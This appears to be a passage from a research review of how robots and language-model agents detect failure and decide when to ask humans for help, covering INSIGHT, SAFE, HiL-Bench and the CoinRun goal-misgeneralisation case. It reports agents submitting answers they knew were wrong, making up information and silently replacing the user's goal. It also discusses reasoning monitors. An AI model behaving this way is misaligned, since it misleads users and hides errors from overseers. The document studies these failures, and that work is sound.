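A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Some, such as π0-FAST, produce the robot's next movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Each token has a probability distribution, so the signals used in CoinRun apply here too.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, computed four numbers for every token. Two of them are the entropy and the negative log-probability of the chosen token. The other two use the level of the logits, and one of these is meant to measure ignorance. It converts the K largest logits into amounts of evidence α and calculates:

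ignorance = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

If K is 10, the result is 0.5 when every α is 1 and 0.1 when every α is 9, although the evidence is spread evenly over the ten options in both cases.

A small neural network takes these numbers for all the tokens in one step and outputs a help score. If the score is high, the robot asks for help instead of carrying out the movements, so it can raise an alarm early.

The researchers trained this network in two ways. For *strong* labels, an expert examined every step and marked it as needing help if the proposed action did not contribute to the task. For *weak* labels, they recorded only whether the whole run succeeded. Weak training combines the scores ℓₜ of the individual steps into one score for the run:

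ℓ = (1/λ) ln Σₜ exp(λℓₜ)

When λ is 6, the result is close to the highest step score. For example, steps with scores of −2, −2 and 1 give almost exactly 1, so one high-scoring step is enough to predict failure.

For comparison, the researchers set thresholds by *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled examples to keep an error rate below a chosen limit, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The error rate here was the share of needed requests that were missed, and the limit was 20%.

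The robot, an arm in a toy kitchen, lifted vegetables and moved a pot. It completed 160 runs with familiar arrangements and 469 with objects that were moved, turned or unfamiliar. In the table, precision is the share of the robot's requests made at steps where it needed help, according to the expert, and recall is the share of those steps at which it asked.

| Method | Precision, familiar | Recall, familiar | Precision, shifted | Recall, shifted |
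|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, strong labels | 80% | 78% | 73% | 43% |
| Network, weak labels | 85% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold, strong labels | 32% | 82% | 45% | 75% |
| Entropy threshold, weak labels | 32% | 76% | 53% | 10% |

A robot that asked for help at random would have a precision equal to the share of steps that needed help. From the reported figures, this share works out to about 27% in the familiar runs and 43% in the shifted ones. After the shift, the entropy threshold with strong labels was therefore hardly better than chance. The network with strong labels was still clearly better than chance, but it missed more than half the steps that needed help.

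This difference does not show in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In the shifted runs, the entropy threshold scored 0.56 and the network 0.53, but asking at every step would have scored about 0.60.

In a separate timing test, failed runs lasted about 15 steps. The network with strong labels first asked for help at step 5.6 on average, an entropy threshold with weak labels at step 6.9, and the network with weak labels at step 7.9. The network with strong labels also asked most often, on 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones. The test did not record when mistakes happened, so these averages don't show whether the requests came before them. From watching the runs, Karli and colleagues report that the network with strong labels often asked before a failure became irreversible, while the network with weak labels sometimes asked only after the robot had stopped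 making progress.

Training on more varied failures seems to help. The researchers applied the strongly trained network to a simulated robot with different tasks. It detected 39% of failed runs after training only on the familiar kitchen runs and 72% after training on both sets.

### Failure detection from hidden features

*SAFE* (2025) takes its signal from the features in the final hidden layer of a VLA model, before the model turns them into actions. These features are comparable to the latent representation in CoinRun. A small network learns from them using runs labeled only as successes or failures.

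One version of the detector scores each step from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores so far. Training pushes this total up throughout a failed run, including the steps before anything has gone wrong. The detector can therefore learn early signs of trouble, but it may also learn that some situations tend to end badly.

On tasks left out of its training, this version ranked a failed run above a successful one 78% of the time, averaged over four combinations of model and simulator. For the two models that output tokens, the average was 77%, compared with 62% for the best of four signals based on token probabilities. Those signals were not trained on failures, so some of the difference probably comes from the labels rather than the hidden layer.

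Detectors that measure distance from known examples lost more accuracy on unfamiliar tasks than *SAFE* did. In one simulator, the score of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 88% on familiar tasks to 53% on new ones, while *SAFE* fell from 90% to 85%. A robot can succeed at a task it has never seen, so treating unfamiliarity as failure produces false alarms. However, the tasks were new to the detector, not necessarily to the robot. In the other simulator, developers had already fine-tuned the VLA models on the same benchmark.

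*SAFE* also uses conformal prediction, but to limit false alarms instead of missed requests. Its threshold varies over time so that at most a chosen share of successful runs ever crosses it. A 5% limit therefore allows a false alarm in at most one successful run in 20, which is much stricter than allowing false alarms on 5% of individual steps. The guarantee assumes that new successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which came from familiar tasks. It doesn't limit missed failures.

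The paper reports that its method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and detection time than the other methods it tested. In one illustrated run, the features moved into a region associated with failure when the robot dropped a pot, so an alarm at that moment would come late.

### Requests based on a robot's progress

A help signal can also be based on the robot's progress instead of its network. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides when a robot exploring unknown terrain should request help. Its inputs are the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, a map of nearby obstacles and the time since its last request. The policy was trained on 134 simulated runs. Nobody had to label individual steps, because the training program calculated how much new ground the robot covered with and without help.

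In the reward for this training, a step on which the robot makes progress by itself earns 1 point. A request that leads to help and then to progress earns:

1 + 10 / (1 + exp(−Δarea))

Since Δarea is positive, this is always more than 6 points. Such a reward could encourage the robot to ask for help when it was about to make progress anyway. The researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help to check whether it made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

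They then tested the policy outdoors on Spot, a four-legged robot. Each of 20 participants supervised three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's object detections. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule and asked for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Measure | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
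|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The policy trained in simulated tunnels still worked on a real robot outdoors, although the trial covered only one task at one site. The robot recovered slightly faster with the learned policy (11 seconds versus 14), but the difference was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues did not test a robot that asked for help at random, which was the most informative comparison in CoinRun.

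Robots mostly make such requests when they are already in trouble, which is acceptable if a person can still guide them out. In CoinRun, a monitor that measured progress by how far right the character had moved would detect no problem until the character reached the wall.

### Predicting a failure and preventing it

A detector that predicts failures accurately may still not improve an agent's success rate. The benefit depends on how often help rescues a failing run and how often it disrupts one that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks, and a detector catches 90% of those failures but raises a false alarm on 10% of the successes, so it is right 90% of the time. If help rescues only one in ten detected failures and ruins 30% of the successful runs it interrupts, the rescues would add 1.8 percentage points to the success rate and the interruptions would subtract 2.4,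 for a net loss of 0.6 points.

In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed a related problem in language-model agents that do simulated household tasks. In the harder tasks, people give vague hints about where an object is and may move it. They trained a separate language model to predict from the current situation whether the agent would succeed, using only the outcomes of earlier runs as labels. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, the separate model's predictions were right for 90% of the harder tasks.

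They then used the predicted difficulty to decide, step by step, when a weaker agent should hand over to a stronger one.

| When the stronger agent takes over | Harder tasks completed | Steps of help per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 |
| At random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| At random, 30% of steps | 50% | 2.9 |
| High predicted difficulty, 10% setting | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| High predicted difficulty, 30% setting | 42.5% | 1.8 |
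| Learned request policy, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Always | 67.5% | 7.8 |

Using the accurate predictor to decide when to ask for help did slightly worse than asking at random. Min and colleagues explain that help briefly made the situation easier, but the weaker agent then resumed control and got into difficulty again, and this repeated until the steps ran out. The one-step protocol in CoinRun has the same weakness at the right-hand wall.

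Their alternative also takes into account what happens after a request. The researchers first recorded runs with help at random moments, to learn where the agent ends up with and without it. They then set a price r for each request and calculated when asking is worthwhile. In simplified form, the agent should ask when:

Δp > r × ΔM

Here Δp is how much asking now raises the chance of success, and ΔM is how many requests it is expected to add. If asking raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 and adds half a request on average, it is worthwhile at any penalty per request below 0.4. A higher penalty leads to fewer requests, so designers can adjust it until the expected number fits their budget, without collecting new data. They then train a language model to imitate the resulting decisions.

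With about one step of help per task, this policy came close to the success rate of constant help. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The predictor succeeded on just two fewer tasks than random asking at the 10% setting, and the learned policy succeeded on six more than random asking.

The learned policy was also weaker in situations missing from the recorded runs. The agent succeeded 49% of the time on training tasks that led to such situations, compared with 63% on the others. Help could also leave the weaker agent somewhere it had never been in training, where it sometimes chose actions the environment did not allow.

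### Asking for missing information

A language-model agent can also ask for help in words, without any separate signal or threshold. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents judge when to ask.

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. People edited each task so that it contained several *blockers*, which are pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent has to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can question a simulated human, which answers only if the question targets a blocker.

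Many blockers become clear only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The main measure, Ask-F1, is an F1 score in which precision is the share of questions that target a blocker and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The score therefore discourages an agent from asking about everything.

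The next table gives results for six of the ten models tested. A task counts as solved if the agent gets it right in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
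| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The scores do not cover models released since. Small differences between models also mean little, because the leading models' solution rates have margins of error of about five percentage points either way on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

Lack of skill explains little of the low solution rates on SQL tasks, because the four models in the main comparison solved 86% to 91% of the tasks when given all the information. The rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task. An agent that has an independent 50% chance of finding each of four blockers finds all four only 6% of the time.

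Some agents noticed a problem but did not get it resolved. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 SQL runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but pursued the wrong objective or made up information. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning might catch cases like these, but it would be less useful for agents that seldom notice the problem, such as the GPT models in the same analysis.

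### Training an agent to ask

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, to ask better questions. Each question about an unresolved blocker earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of a task, the agent earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

This reward encourages asking. In a task with four blockers, finding another one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end. A question is then worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker.

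In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and also raised the share of tasks solved. A model trained on only one of these task types also asked better questions on the other, though the gains were smaller than from training on that type directly.

The transfer between the two types of task shows that the model learned more than a list of SQL terms to ask about. Trinh and colleagues go further and conclude that it learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The evidence doesn't establish this, because both types of task contained the same three kinds of blocker, used the same tool for asking questions and rewarded the same behaviour. Each test set also had only 30 tasks. The results don't show that the model would question a goal that seemed perfectly clear.

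### What usage logs leave out

Developers could also count how often their deployed agents stop to ask. This would help them estimate how much of people's time the requests take, but the count would leave out requests an agent should have made but didn't. If an agent asks for clarification on 5% of its tasks, that may be because only 5% are unclear, or because 40% are unclear and the agent guesses on the other 35%.

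HiL-Bench shows how misleading a log could be. Its SQL tasks contained four blockers on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of them. The researchers could calculate this figure only because they had put the blockers there themselves. Without it, the agent might have seemed restrained and reasonable in its judgement, because it asked an average of one question per task and 55% of its questions were relevant.

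A user's later corrections would reveal some of the times an agent should have asked for help but didn't, though not those that led to mistakes the user never notices. Scale Labs argues that the ability to ask at the right time is now a property of the whole system, including programs such as Claude Code and Codex that give a model its tools and instructions. The same model might therefore ask more often in one product than in another.

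### How these tests differ from CoinRun

The CoinRun agent lacked neither skill nor information, but its goal was wrong. The newer studies mostly test other problems.

| Study | Main problem tested | Source of the signal | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karli and colleagues | Failed robot skills | Token probabilities and logits | Each step, or the outcome |
| *SAFE* | Failed robot skills | Hidden features | Outcome |
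| Jiang and colleagues | Robot stuck or exploring inefficiently | Movement, progress and map | Progress calculated from logs |
| Min and colleagues | Weak agent with vague instructions | Separate model that reads the situation | Outcome, with and without help |
| Trinh and colleagues | Missing or conflicting information | The agent's own decision to ask | List of blockers |

Some failures in HiL-Bench look more like a wrong goal. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In 15 of 21 SQL runs that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it replaced the goal in this way from the start, even though it could ask questions. However, the study doesn't show that the replacement goal came from something that had worked in training, as "move right" had in CoinRun.

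The need for labels is another obstacle. To train a detector like *SAFE* for CoinRun, designers would need runs in which the agent missed a displaced coin. If they had levels that produced such runs, they could use those levels to correct the agent's goal instead.

A detector trained on other failures might still help when a robot pursues the wrong goal, if the robot's hidden features are similar in both cases. In *SAFE*, these features looked alike across failures on different tasks, which gives some reason to test this. But a robot that smoothly puts the wrong object in the right place may have the same features as one that is succeeding. An informative test would compare how often the detector catches such runs with how often it catches runs in which the robot fumbles or drops something.
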